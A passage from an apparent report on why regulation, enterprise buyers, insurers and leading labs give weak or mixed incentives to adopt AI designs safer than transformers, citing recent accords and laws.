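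New rules also give investors and customers little reason to leave transformers. In September, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press calls it self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and nobody can enforce it in court. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to manage and report serious risks. The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A safer design might make compliance easier, but the rules don't explicitly favor it over a transformer with good safeguards.

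When banks, hospitals and public bodies buy AI systems, they want audit records, control over where their data goes and a supplier they can hold liable, as Taboga explains. A large company can promise these things for an ordinary transformer, while a start-up with a safer network may not have the money to back such a promise. Insurers could in principle charge less for a safer design, but they would need a record of past insurance claims to set the discount, and a design with hardly any customers has no such record.

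A laboratory that has to shelve a finished model loses revenue while its competitors keep selling theirs, which gives it a stronger incentive to adopt a design that would prevent the problem. Leading laboratories may therefore be the most promising customers for safer designs. They would still compare the price of a new design with the price of better monitoring and containment, which they can add to a transformer they have already trained.
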